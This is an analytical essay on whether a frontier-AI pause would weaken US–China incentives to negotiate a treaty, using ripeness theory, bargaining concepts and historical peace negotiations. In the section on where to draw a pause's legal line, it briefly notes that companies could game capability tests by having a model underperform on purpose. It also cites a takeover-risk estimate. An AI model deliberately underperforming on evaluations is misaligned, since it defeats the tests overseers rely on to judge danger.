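# Would an AI pause remove the pressure to negotiate? Ripeness theory, hurting stalemates and AI treaties

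## What is the dispute about, and what does a pause mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A pause is a temporary halt to, or strict limit on, advancing frontier AI. People who believe that such systems could do catastrophic harm have proposed pauses of various lengths since 2023. Many of them ultimately want a treaty in which the United States and China both accept limits on what their companies may train. Whether a pause would bring that treaty nearer depends on how governments negotiate, and two plausible arguments lead to opposite answers.

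According to one of them, governments bargain seriously when their present course hurts. The political scientist I. William Zartman made this the centre of his theory of "ripeness", which holds that serious talks begin only when both sides see themselves stuck in a painful deadlock and both see a negotiated way out. Zartman had wars in mind, so applying his theory to AI is an inference. If fear of the race and the cost of running it push Washington and Beijing to negotiate, a pause removes some of both, and either government may decide that a treaty can wait.

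The opposing argument is that a pause would give negotiators time to settle what to limit and how to check it, without the systems changing in the meantime. Settling these questions is hard while the systems change every few months and each side worries about falling behind during the talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible future in which both sides slow down or stop to gain time for technical safety work and for society to adapt. Much of the published case for extra time gives similar reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an extra year or two mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a July 2026 letter that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees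 of frontier companies wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight. The claim that diplomats would use the same months to finish a treaty needs separate evidence.

### The parties, and the line they would have to draw

The governments that matter most are those of the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of China's. The companies that train these models are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and their competitors in China. A government can order its companies to stop, but it relies on them, or on auditors with access to them, to know what they are doing. The companies also compete with one another. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the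 mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and expected Elon Musk, who runs xAI, to refuse.

Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China sign an agreement while some countries that are weaker in AI, but not negligible, stay outside it. One of these countries might buy enough chips to roughly catch up with the leading signatories, which would give the signatories a reason to leave.

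Any pause with legal force also needs a line between what it forbids and what it allows. In 2023 most proposals drew the line at computing power, for example by banning models trained with more of it than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Finke also assumes a cap on training computation, but concedes that it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would draw the line by capability. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that a government measure what models can do and adjust its restrictions to the results. Capability tracks the danger more closely than computing power does, but companies could game the tests, for instance by having a model underperform.

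### Five kinds of pause

*Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. One of them, David Manheim, concluded afterwards that many opponents were attacking something the supporters had not proposed. The account sorts pauses largely by purpose and timing: six months starting now, a stop just before dangerous systems appear, a stop until regulators are ready, or a total stop. For negotiation, the more important questions are who stops, who checks that they have stopped, and what ends the pause.

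| Kind of pause | Who stops | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's voluntary halt | A single developer | The company, or evaluators it lets in | The company's own decision |
| One state's halt | Every developer under one government | That government, or auditors it appoints | A new law or order, or rules that replace the halt |
| Parallel unilateral restraint | Several states or companies, each by its own choice | Each watches the others from outside | Any participant's change of mind |
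| Agreed temporary freeze | All signatories | Each signatory by its own means, or a joint body | A date, unless the parties renew |
| Verified halt of indefinite length | All signatories | An international authority with inspectors | A judgement that development has become safe, or the collapse of the agreement |

Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 falls between a company halt and a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed training its next model. Research with older models can continue during the 14 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not call this a pause; he considers pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic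 is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to braking from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. In his view, the driver has to stop the car. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who do the checking and are supposed to have the same access as an employee. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that they have less access in practice because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

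The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already order a temporary pause on its own, with little preparation, by requiring AI companies to use their computing power only to run finished models for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors could check this fairly easily, though companies might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently. The project treats such a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, considers an American moratorium that would last until there was a convincing, science-backed way to bound the risks, which is a more demanding condition. It argues that this moratorium would probably be good even without progress on international enforcement. A pause has some support in Congress, where Representative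 Yassamin Ansari has called to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Objections to "a pause" often apply only to a one-sided halt. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which thezvi reads as an objection to halting American work while China continues. A halt covering both countries would avoid that objection, but not Amodei's other two, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

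Parallel restraint is meant to ease the fear of pausing alone without waiting for a signed treaty. One AI Futures Project proposal would have Washington tighten its limits if China regulates similarly and loosen them if China accelerates. For companies, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Competition law could be an obstacle for American companies that tried this, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety work. The larger weakness is that nobody has a right to inspect anyone else's data centre. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The campaign group PauseAI concludes that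 neither companies nor countries will stop for long on their own, and that the goal must be a treaty.

Finke proposes an agreed freeze of five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising the cap on training. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the freeze by two years or let it end. A signatory facing extraordinary events could leave at four months' notice. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so a state's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

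A verified halt depends on inspection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has no planned expiry date and would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspection might work. Inspectors employed by an international authority would monitor compliance with controls on chips and research. Companies would have to stop research into stronger models but could keep serving their existing ones. Axios' *First look* describes another proposal, from the AI Futures Project, for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. It relies on similar openness but lets companies keep scaling up slowly.

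Governments have to negotiate the freeze and the verified halt, so neither can prevent the talks that produce it. The worry about lost pressure can only concern the next round, in which the parties would try to turn a temporary arrangement into a lasting one. For those who want a verified halt of indefinite length, the pause is the treaty. The other three kinds of pause, a halt by one company, by one state, or by several in parallel, can come before any talks, so the worry applies fully to them.

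### Starting talks, signing a treaty, signing a strong one

People discussing a "deal" on AI tend to merge three outcomes: starting talks, concluding a treaty, and concluding a treaty strong enough to restrain the work that creates the danger, with checks good enough to expose cheating. Governments can reach one of these without reaching the next. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these steps include no enforcement or verification and restrain neither country's AI work. Finke gives an older example of a weak treaty. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its signatories to research but imposed no binding emissions cuts,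 which came later under the Montreal Protocol.

Zartman's deadlock is a condition for talks to start, while the argument from time and calm mostly concerns what happens afterwards, when officials have to agree on definitions and inspections. Both could be right. A pause might keep talks from starting if it is declared before they exist, but let them finish if it is declared a year into them. Time probably matters more for making an agreement strong than for getting it signed. The employees' letter states that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately, so frightened governments could sign an agreement next month and have no good way to verify compliance. The 2025 draft treaty allows for this by proceeding in stages, starting with transparency measures, because its drafters see no political will yet for the full agreement.

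### Reservation value and hazard rate

Two ideas, one from the study of bargaining and one from the study of risk, make the dispute more exact. The first is a party's reservation value, which is what it expects to get without an agreement, and so the least it will accept in one. Suppose a dealer has offered a man $4,000 for his car. He will refuse any private buyer who offers less. The buyer can find an equivalent car elsewhere for $5,000 and will not pay more than that. Any price in between suits both, so the room for a deal is $1,000. If the dealer raises the offer to $4,800, the room shrinks to $200, although the car and the buyer are the same. If the dealer offers $5,200, no price suits both the seller and the private buyer.

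In talks on AI, a government's reservation value is what it expects from carrying on without a treaty, counting both the risk of disaster and the chance of coming out ahead. If a pause makes life without a treaty safer and less burdensome for both governments, both reservation values rise and there are fewer deals that both would accept. This is the argument that a pause removes the pressure to negotiate, put in bargaining terms. But a pause can also lower the reservation value of a government that expected to win the race, because it reduces that government's prospect of winning.

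The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 5 of every 100 light bulbs that work at the start of a month fail during it, the hazard rate is 5% a month. A bulb then has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of lasting a year and a 46% chance of failing within it. Adding up twelve months of 5% would give 60%, which is too high because a bulb that fails in March cannot fail again in April.

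The AI Futures Project uses a rate of this sort for catastrophe. In its illustration, each of three companies has a risk of roughly 1% a month. Over eighteen months, or 54 company-months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. This is close to the project's round figure of 40% for an irreversible AI takeover.

The hazard rate for a treaty is the chance that talks succeed in a given month if they haven't already. Suppose, using invented figures and constant rates for simplicity, that without a pause this chance is 4% and twelve months remain before systems arrive that no treaty could control. The chance of a treaty is then 1 − 0.96^12, or 39%. With a pause, the pressure drops and the monthly chance falls to 2%, but the negotiators have thirty-six months, so the chance of a treaty rises to 1 − 0.98^36, or 52%. If the pause instead cut the monthly chance below about 1.35%, it would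 make a treaty less likely.

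## What makes parties start to negotiate?

The hazard-rate example assumed that governments under less pressure are less likely to conclude a treaty in any given month. Ripeness theory supplies the best-known reasons for expecting this. *Ripeness* (Zartman 2000) argues that parties take up a workable proposal only when they can no longer get what they want on their own and trying to is hurting them. Until then, the terms on offer achieve little, though scholars of negotiation had mostly concentrated on them. By the time the parties take up a workable proposal, it has usually been around for a long time.

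Zartman condenses the theory into six propositions. The first is that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. Serious talks that began without ripeness would therefore count against the theory, but a ripe moment that neither the parties nor a mediator seized would not. The word "serious" matters because governments also negotiate to rest and rearm their troops, or to satisfy an ally who insists on it. Zartman excludes such talks, but admits that they are hard to tell from serious ones at the outset, when the negotiators' own motives may be mixed. Critics have called the theory circular, but he replies that an observer can look for signs of ripeness without knowing whether talks followed.

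### A painful deadlock and a way out

The second proposition defines a conflict as ripe when both parties perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. One government might be losing soldiers while its opponent is losing foreign loans.

To see a way out, each side only has to believe that the two of them could find a settlement by negotiating, and that the other side believes this too and is willing to look for one. Neither needs to have a particular settlement in mind. Zartman uses "requitement" for the expectation that the opponent will repay concessions with concessions. His original definition of ripeness also required a leader on each side who could speak for it and make it comply. He later dropped this requirement because it concerns how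 a party is organised, not what it perceives, but he still considers such leaders necessary for productive talks.

Zartman compares a stalemate to a plateau that stretches on without relief. The parties can suffer on it for years without a reason to act now rather than later. A precipice is a point ahead where things suddenly get much worse, so it works as a deadline. A catastrophe that the parties have just suffered or narrowly avoided can have the same effect. In his view, a stalemate is most effective at pushing parties to negotiate when a catastrophe is near, but a plateau alone can make a conflict ripe.

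Fronts move, however, and two sides are rarely matched exactly, so Zartman also gives a dynamic version, in which the stronger side is losing its advantage while the weaker side grows stronger, and both changes hurt. In Bosnia in 1995, a Croatian offensive and NATO bombing drove back the Serbs, who had been winning. The American negotiator Richard Holbrooke then told Bosnia's president that the Croat and Bosniak forces had probably conquered as much as they ever would, and that continuing would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny". Those forces might not have been able to hold their gains, so the Serbs' setback might not have lasted.

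### From prisoner's dilemma to chicken

According to Zartman, a ripening conflict changes in the parties' eyes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. He gives no payoffs, so the ones here are invented. Two sides in a war, A and B, each choose between offering terms and fighting on. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first. Before the conflict ripens, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

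| | B offers terms | B fights on |
|---|---|---|
| A offers terms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fights on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B offers terms, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by fighting on. If B fights on, A gets 2 by fighting too, but only 1 by offering terms, because B then takes most of what it wants. A therefore does better by fighting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both fight and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by settling.

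Now the war turns into a costly deadlock. Only the payoffs for mutual fighting change, and the result is a game of chicken:

| | B offers terms | B fights on |
|---|---|---|
| A offers terms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fights on | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps fighting, A now gets 1 by offering terms and 0 by fighting. Mutual fighting has become the worst outcome for both sides, like a head-on crash in a game of chicken.

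The change from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken makes it less dangerous to approach the enemy first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side whose offer is refused ends up with 1, which is worse than the 2 it would have had by fighting on. In chicken it still gets 1, but fighting on would have left it with 0. The game changes only if the war becomes painful enough to push the payoff from continued fighting below 1. If that payoff fell only from 2 to 1.5, both sides would be worse off but would still fight. Relief that raised the payoff from 0 back above 1 would return them to the prisoner's dilemma.

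Chicken does not guarantee a settlement either. A side that expects its opponent to give way does best by fighting on, since that is worth 4 and offering terms is worth 3, and both may hold out in that hope. If each thinks the other equally likely to offer terms or to fight, both choices are worth 2 on average. If each then in effect tosses a coin, they will keep fighting a quarter of the time. To avoid this, they need a way to make each side's concession depend on the other's, which is roughly what Zartman's way out provides.

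### Perception and the evidence for it

The third proposition is that a hurting stalemate has objective and subjective elements, but only the subjective ones are necessary and sufficient. The stalemate exists once leaders believe they are in one, however flimsy the evidence, and not before, even if the deadlock is plain to outsiders. Zartman's clearest example is South Africa between 1990 and 1994, where the white government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, negotiated because both saw a catastrophe coming, not because of present casualties. The example is relevant to AI because most of the feared harm there also lies ahead. However, Zartman adds that leaders in major conflicts usually recognise a stalemate late, after they have tried everything else.

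More pressure does not always make talks more likely, because pain can also make a party more stubborn. Most people respond to opposition by trying harder, and a government under pressure tends to think worse of its opponent, which makes resistance look more justified. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, the United States pressured Iran, believing that increasing pain would bring it to negotiate. According to an interpretation that Zartman reports, Iran's leaders took the pressure as proof that the Americans had not repented, and so as a reason to hold out. Zartman's theory makes pressure central, but he concedes that the theory does not indicate when a party will switch from trying to break out of a deadlock to looking for a settlement.

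Because perceptions are hard to observe, the fourth proposition describes what to look for. A conflict is ripe if the parties express pain, deadlock, an inability to bear further escalation and a sense that there is a way out, and if their complaints have some basis in casualties, costs or similar facts. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, Zartman and de Soto's 2010 handbook for mediators, turns this into a checklist. The best evidence of a stalemate is a failed attempt to escalate. Costs hurt more when they exceed what leaders had told the public to expect, or when they crowd out spending that people want. Who suffers also matters. South Africa's ruling minority, for example, began to take notice in 1985 and 1986, when the bodies of white soldiers came home from Angola.

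Foreign backers may feel the stalemate before the warring parties do. In 1979, the backers of each side in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, found that the war was damaging their relations with other countries, so they pressed the parties to accept mediation. Zartman and de Soto list dropped preconditions, prisoner exchanges and kinder words about the other side as signs of a way out. A unilateral ceasefire is ambiguous because it may be only a chance to rearm. Leaders who have lost confidence in victory may reveal it in leaks or private messages while their official statements deny it, so an outsider can easily miss a ripe moment.

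### Angola and Namibia, 1987–88

In the 1980s South Africa controlled Namibia and fought in southern Angola against the Angolan army and its Cuban allies. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, wanted an agreement under which the Cubans would leave Angola, the South Africans would leave Namibia, and Namibia would become independent. For years neither side was in a stalemate painful enough to make it accept one.

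In his memoirs, which Zartman quotes at length, Crocker calls the second half of 1987 "the great turning point". Both sides escalated, with heavy fighting in southeastern Angola from November and large Cuban reinforcements. Around Cuito Cuanavale, both armies tried and failed to move the front line. Zartman and de Soto date this fighting to 1986, but Crocker was negotiating at the time, so his dates are probably more accurate. In December he still thought conditions for talks were poor. By the end of January 1988 he thought the negotiation was about to change permanently, and in early May he brought Angola, Cuba and South Africa together in London. Fighting that began in the southwest that month also ended in a draw, and by late June Crocker considered the stalemate confirmed.

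Both sides could have escalated again, but they had less reason to expect a different result and knew roughly what they would lose by trying. This fits the theory well, but the order of events fits it less neatly because the London talks came before the last round of fighting. Crocker describes the stalemate as both a cause and a reflection of political decisions, so the fighting did not simply force the politicians to negotiate.

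As the Cold War wound down, the foreign backers of the governments and rebel movements involved found that the war was no longer worth supporting, and according to Zartman and de Soto they pressed their clients to negotiate seriously. Some of the timing may therefore be due more to American and Soviet pressure than to the fighting at Cuito Cuanavale.

### El Salvador after November 1989

El Salvador's government had been fighting the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) for most of the 1980s. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations official who mediated the peace and later wrote the handbook with Zartman, had seen several earlier initiatives fail. The guerrillas had been reviewing their strategy since 1988 and were coming to think that delay did not entirely favor them.

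In November 1989 the guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the war. They fought their way into the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government, and the popular uprising they had hoped to set off did not come. The government's right wing and the wealthy families who backed it learned that the army could not keep the guerrillas out of the capital, let alone destroy them. Zartman quotes de Soto as writing that the offensive "codified the existence of a mutually hurting stalemate".

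Rising farming costs also changed the views of the large landowners, who had been the main supporters of the governing party, ARENA. They moved their business into urban industry and trade, and could then accept a settlement that gave up some land for peace. As Zartman and de Soto point out, this left the army as the only supporter of the government's war policy, and the army was stuck in a stalemate.

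De Soto's testimony is firsthand, but it is not independent of the theory. He published it ten years after the offensive, using Zartman's vocabulary. It is good evidence that a practitioner found the idea useful for explaining what he had seen, but weaker evidence that he could have recognised that the moment was ripe without knowing that peace had followed.

### Seizing the moment and finishing the talks

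The fifth proposition concerns mediators, who can turn a ripe moment into negotiations. They can also help parties feel a stalemate that exists but that they do not yet feel. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, did this with Golda Meir's Israeli cabinet in the 1970s. According to Zartman and de Soto, he assured the ministers that he understood their refusal to negotiate with Egypt, then lamented how the lost opportunity would look years later, when they knew its consequences. Parties can also start negotiating without a mediator, as South Africa's did.

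The sixth proposition is that a hurting stalemate can start negotiations, but the parties also need an attractive prospect to finish them successfully. Zartman calls this a mutually enticing opportunity. If pain is their only motive, they tend to stop at a ceasefire once the worst is over. His examples are the 1984 Lusaka agreement in southern Africa and the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, which suspended the violence without settling the disputes.

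The attraction of a settlement only partly replaces the pain of the stalemate. Zartman holds that the parties must keep feeling stuck during the talks, or they may drop out and try again to win. If he is right, the parties need pressure to finish talks as well as to start them, and a pause declared halfway through could still do harm.

*Ripeness revisited*, a later restatement of the theory, warns of a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", in which neither side is winning but the leaders can live with the situation, so they reject offers that look fair to outsiders. Examples of such offers include a federal plan for Cyprus in 2004 and a formula negotiated in Sri Lanka in 2003. The leaders' comfort mattered more than that of the population, which was often suffering badly. According to the same work, mediators can try to lower each party's reservation value by making the status quo less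 comfortable.

### Readiness as a matter of degree

Zartman's conditions are either present or absent, and he applies them to the two parties together. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, the social psychologist Dean Pruitt (2005) replaces ripeness with the more flexible idea of "readiness", which each party has to a greater or lesser degree. The readier a party is, the more likely it is to propose or accept negotiations.

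A party's readiness to negotiate depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that talks will succeed. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, explains that motivation grows when a party sees that it is not winning, and more so if it is losing or faces costs or risks it finds intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders also increases readiness, and strong enough pressure can bring even pessimistic parties into talks. Secret exploratory contacts require less readiness than formal negotiations, so a party can begin them while it is still unsure and become readier through what it hears.

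Pruitt traced this process in three conflicts that ended in agreements. Before the Oslo agreement of 1993, Norwegians hosted secret talks between officers of the Palestine Liberation Organization and academics close to the Israeli government. After five meetings in about four months, the government was optimistic enough to send diplomats. Before the South African government recognised the ANC and freed political prisoners, an executive of a British mining company chaired three years of secret meetings in England between the ANC and white academics close to that government. In the main channel in Northern Ireland, the British government and Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army, passed messages through two intermediaries for about nine years without meeting face to face.

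In all three cases the parties first learned what the other side wanted and whether it was serious, then outlined an agreement in unusual detail. A second secret channel carried much the same message, which made it easier to believe. When a reporter exposed one of the Northern Irish channels, the other continued.

Pruitt thinks the face-to-face talks went faster because the parties needed each other's help. South Africa's white leaders believed that only the ANC could end the strikes and township revolts and persuade other countries to lift sanctions, while the ANC could not build a new political order without white cooperation. The Irish Republican Army, by contrast, could offer Britain only an end to its attacks. Pruitt acknowledges that its campaign had also been bloodier than the others. He describes the resulting theory as speculative, and three cases, all successes, cannot show how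 often similar contacts raise hopes and then fail.

Leaders who are ready to negotiate can still fail if too few of the people behind them are ready too. Pruitt therefore redefines a ripe conflict as one with a broad "central coalition" of people on both sides who are ready to negotiate. The better organised or armed the extremists on one side are, the broader that side's part of the coalition has to be to keep them from wrecking the talks or the agreement.

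If ripeness is either present or absent, a pause that relieves the pain can end it altogether. In readiness theory, readiness varies by degree and depends on optimism as well as motivation, so relief lowers motivation by some amount, but greater optimism might make up for the loss. A pause might therefore leave both governments as ready to negotiate as before if it gave each better reason to trust the other. This would not work if the pause removed their motivation completely, because Pruitt thinks that parties need both motivation and optimism unless outsiders force them to talk.

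Zartman regards most revisions of his theory as refinements or as the same idea in other words, and Pruitt agrees that his own readiness theory is mainly a restatement. The two theories work well together. Cantekin, in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests assessing each party's readiness first and then using ripeness theory for the pair. Measuring readiness by degree also lets researchers follow the parties after talks begin, as *Readiness Theory* (2019) does for the negotiations that ended in agreements in Aceh and Sudan in 2005. Neither theory is well suited to conflicts with many parties, as Pruitt acknowledges.

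### When the moment has not come

Zartman is uneasy about what his theory seems to recommend. If parties negotiate only when a deadlock hurts, diplomats can do little to prevent a conflict in its early stages. Anyone who wants to ripen a conflict has to escalate it until the parties are stuck, then escalate it further until they are in pain, and preferably create the prospect of a catastrophe as well. The ripe moment, he writes, becomes "the godchild of brinkmanship". In the game of chicken, this means making the crash worse and trusting that somebody will swerve. Applied to AI, it would give supporters of a treaty a reason to keep the race frightening, even though the race frightens people because it might end in disaster.

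Zartman would like attractive opportunities to be another way into negotiations, but he found few examples. For conflicts that are not ripe, he recommends ripening and positioning. Ripening means changing what the parties perceive or, failing that, the facts. If a stalemate already exists, a mediator can stress the harm it does and how poor the alternatives are. If there is none, a powerful mediator can create one. The United States sent arms to Israel during the 1973 war, and NATO bombed Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995, in both cases to stop one side from winning. He calls such actions "delicate and dangerous", because a mediator who takes them may no longer seem neutral. A gentler method is to make a settlement more valuable, as Kissinger did by offering American aid as part of an Israeli withdrawal in the Sinai.

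Positioning means preparing for a ripe moment that may come later. Crocker insisted that a lack of ripeness does not excuse doing nothing. He advised giving the parties fresh ideas without getting stuck in details, establishing basic principles, and becoming the channel they would turn to. Zartman adds working out who has to take part, which issues a settlement could resolve and which it should leave aside, what the parties would lose by settling, and how each government would win support at home.

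Crocker did this for six years before the fighting in Angola reached a stalemate. A UN resolution had already laid out a route to Namibian independence, and Zartman and de Soto say that this and the many suggestions from Crocker's team prepared the parties to act quickly once they saw they were stuck. In El Salvador, the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began in November 1986, three years before the offensive. Very little of this preparation required the parties to be hurting already. Working out how inspectors would check an AI data centre is similar preparation, and technical experts could start on it before either government feels any urgency.

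## How well does ripeness theory hold up, and can it forecast an AI treaty?

Technical experts can prepare for a ripe moment without knowing when it will come, but a government deciding whether to push for a treaty this year or wait would like to know. Zartman concedes that his theory cannot predict when a given conflict will become ripe. He thinks social scientists could make such predictions only by assuming that people are not free to choose, including to choose wrongly. A forecaster could still check whether the conditions for ripeness hold and adjust an estimate up or down. How large that adjustment should be depends on how well the theory has held up against criticism and tests.

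### The charge of circularity

Zartman names Roy Licklider and Marieke Kleiboer among the scholars who have accused his ripeness theory of circularity. The problem arises when a scholar concludes that a conflict was ripe because talks began, or that the mediator came too early because talks failed. This reasoning fits every possible outcome, so it can't explain why talks begin or fail. Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*, make the same complaint about how other scholars have typically used the idea. They write that if nobody can recognise ripeness beforehand, it is no better than the American judge Potter Stewart's test for pornography, "I know it when I see it".

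Zartman replies that a researcher can look for ripeness without knowing whether talks followed. That answers the logical objection, but it doesn't help much in practice if scholars apply the definition only to conflicts whose endings they already know. In a fair test, someone would judge ripeness from evidence dated before the talks, preferably without knowing what came next.

The word "serious" is another loophole. Serious talks are hard to tell from tactical ones at the outset, so a defender of the theory could dismiss any talks that began without ripeness as not serious.

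Scholars also disagree about what ripeness is. Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, compared the versions of Zartman, Richard Haass and Stephen Stedman. Haass's definition of ripeness includes a formula that both parties can accept. Parties that have such a formula are already close to an agreement, so the charge of circularity has more force against his version, and Zartman objects that it blurs ripeness with resolution. Kleiboer prefers the term "willingness", which Zartman says keeps the parties' perceptions but drops the stalemate that is supposed to cause them. His objection is reasonable, because "parties negotiate when they are willing to" is closer to a truism than the theory it would replace. Two forecasters using different definitions could study the same rivalry and disagree about whether it is ripe.

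### Cases where the talks took place

Angola and El Salvador, the theory's prime examples, are both conflicts in which talks succeeded. Choosing such cases is less of a problem than it may seem, because the theory claims that serious talks never begin without ripeness, and any counterexample would also have to be a case of serious talks. Zartman himself offers one, the 1991 Madrid peace conference on the Middle East, which he thinks came about because an agreement was attractive and not because of a painful deadlock. He has found few others, so "necessary" probably means "nearly always present".

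Even if ripeness had been present before every successful negotiation, that would not show that it helps predict them, because it could have been just as common when nobody negotiated. The missing information is how often the parties were stuck, in pain and aware of a way out in years without talks.

Zartman does discuss some failures. He argues that mediation had no chance in southern Sudan in the early 1990s, or between Ethiopia and Eritrea in the early 1980s and again in the early 1990s, because the conditions for ripeness were absent, despite former American president Jimmy Carter's skill as a mediator. These contrasts are useful, but scholars judged the conditions absent when they already knew that the mediation had failed. A handful of failures is also little evidence of how common ripeness is in ordinary years.

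### Six mediations in Nagorno-Karabakh

Mooradian and Druckman (1999), in *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, tested ripeness against mediation in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in the early 1990s over this region inside Azerbaijan, which had a mostly Armenian population. The researchers recorded nearly 4,000 events from 1990 through 1995 and rated each on a six-step scale from +3, a significant action toward peace, to −3, substantial violence against an adversary. They then looked for changes after each of six mediation attempts and after the period of intensive combat from April 1993 to February 1994.

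The level of violence did not change significantly after any of the six mediations, but it did after the intensive combat. Caucasus Edition's *Unripe for Peace, Ripe for War*, drawing partly on the same study, shows how deadly this period was. It estimates that about 15,000 of the war's 25,000 deaths occurred in 1993 and 1994, or some 7,500 a year, compared with about 2,000 a year from 1988 to 1992. Mooradian and Druckman conclude that the results support the idea that parties need a mutually hurting stalemate before they will negotiate a ceasefire.

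This study is better evidence than a mediator's memoirs because it includes six attempts that failed to reduce the violence. But there was only one period of intensive combat, so the main finding rests on a single before-and-after comparison. Violence could also have dropped because the armies were running out of supplies, or because one side had taken most of what it wanted, without either government believing that it was stuck. The study also measured violence, whereas Zartman's theory is about the start of serious negotiations. He expects a ceasefire from parties who have only pain to motivate them.

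### Four conflicts in the news reports

Schrodt and his co-authors tried to detect ripeness without having to know what anyone was thinking. They used a computer program to sort news agency reports into categories such as verbal conflict, material conflict and negotiation. The reports covered Israel and the Palestinians, Israel and Lebanon, the former Yugoslavia, and the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone, over periods of thirteen to twenty-four years. If a hurting stalemate leads to talks and talks relieve it, conflict should be high before negotiations and low some time afterwards.

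They first measured the amount of conflict, such as the number of hostile events in the past six months. In the Israeli-Palestinian data, where they tried this measure first, it was high before negotiations, as the theory predicts, but it stayed high afterward. They then measured the change in conflict instead, by subtracting an earlier six-month total from a later one. If news agencies reported 180 hostile events from November to April and 300 from the following July to December, the measure is 300 − 180 = 120, which indicates escalation.

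The change in conflict worked better. In all four conflicts, hostility fell relative to its earlier level after negotiations, usually eight to twelve months later, though between Israelis and Palestinians it took twelve to sixteen. The timing of escalation was much less consistent. Escalation preceded Israeli-Palestinian talks by a year or more, roughly coincided with talks in Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia, and peaked after talks in West Africa. With timing this varied, escalation is of little use for predicting when a treaty will come.

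The researchers then ran the same calculation on cooperative events, which should have increased after successful negotiations. Measured cooperation fell instead, and in three of the four conflicts it followed much the same pattern as hostility. They suspect "media fatigue", in which reporters leave when the shooting stops and news reports then include fewer events of every kind. If they are right, some of the apparent drop in hostility after talks was due to reduced coverage.

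Schrodt and colleagues call their results "a mixed success", which seems fair. They used an eight-month gap for their main comparison partly because of a chance remark by the journalist Robert Kaplan about how long diplomacy takes to work. A bigger limitation is that their measure detects escalation, which also happens when one side is winning, and doesn't capture whether the parties felt stuck. They defend using observable events because nobody can reliably identify the psychological elements in advance, but Zartman defines ripeness entirely by those elements. Other research on timing, including a 2000 study by Patrick Regan and Allan Stam, avoids the problem by using how long a conflict has lasted, which is easy to measure but tests a different idea.

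### Cambodia's three conflicts in one

*The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict* (Amer, 2007) is less favourable to Zartman. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, overthrew its government and supported a new one. The ousted leaders and two smaller groups, supported by China and the United States, fought the new government for more than a decade. The Soviet Union supported Vietnam and the government in Phnom Penh. Southeast Asian countries were also divided. Amer therefore looks for a hurting stalemate at three levels: among the Cambodians, within the region, and among the great powers.

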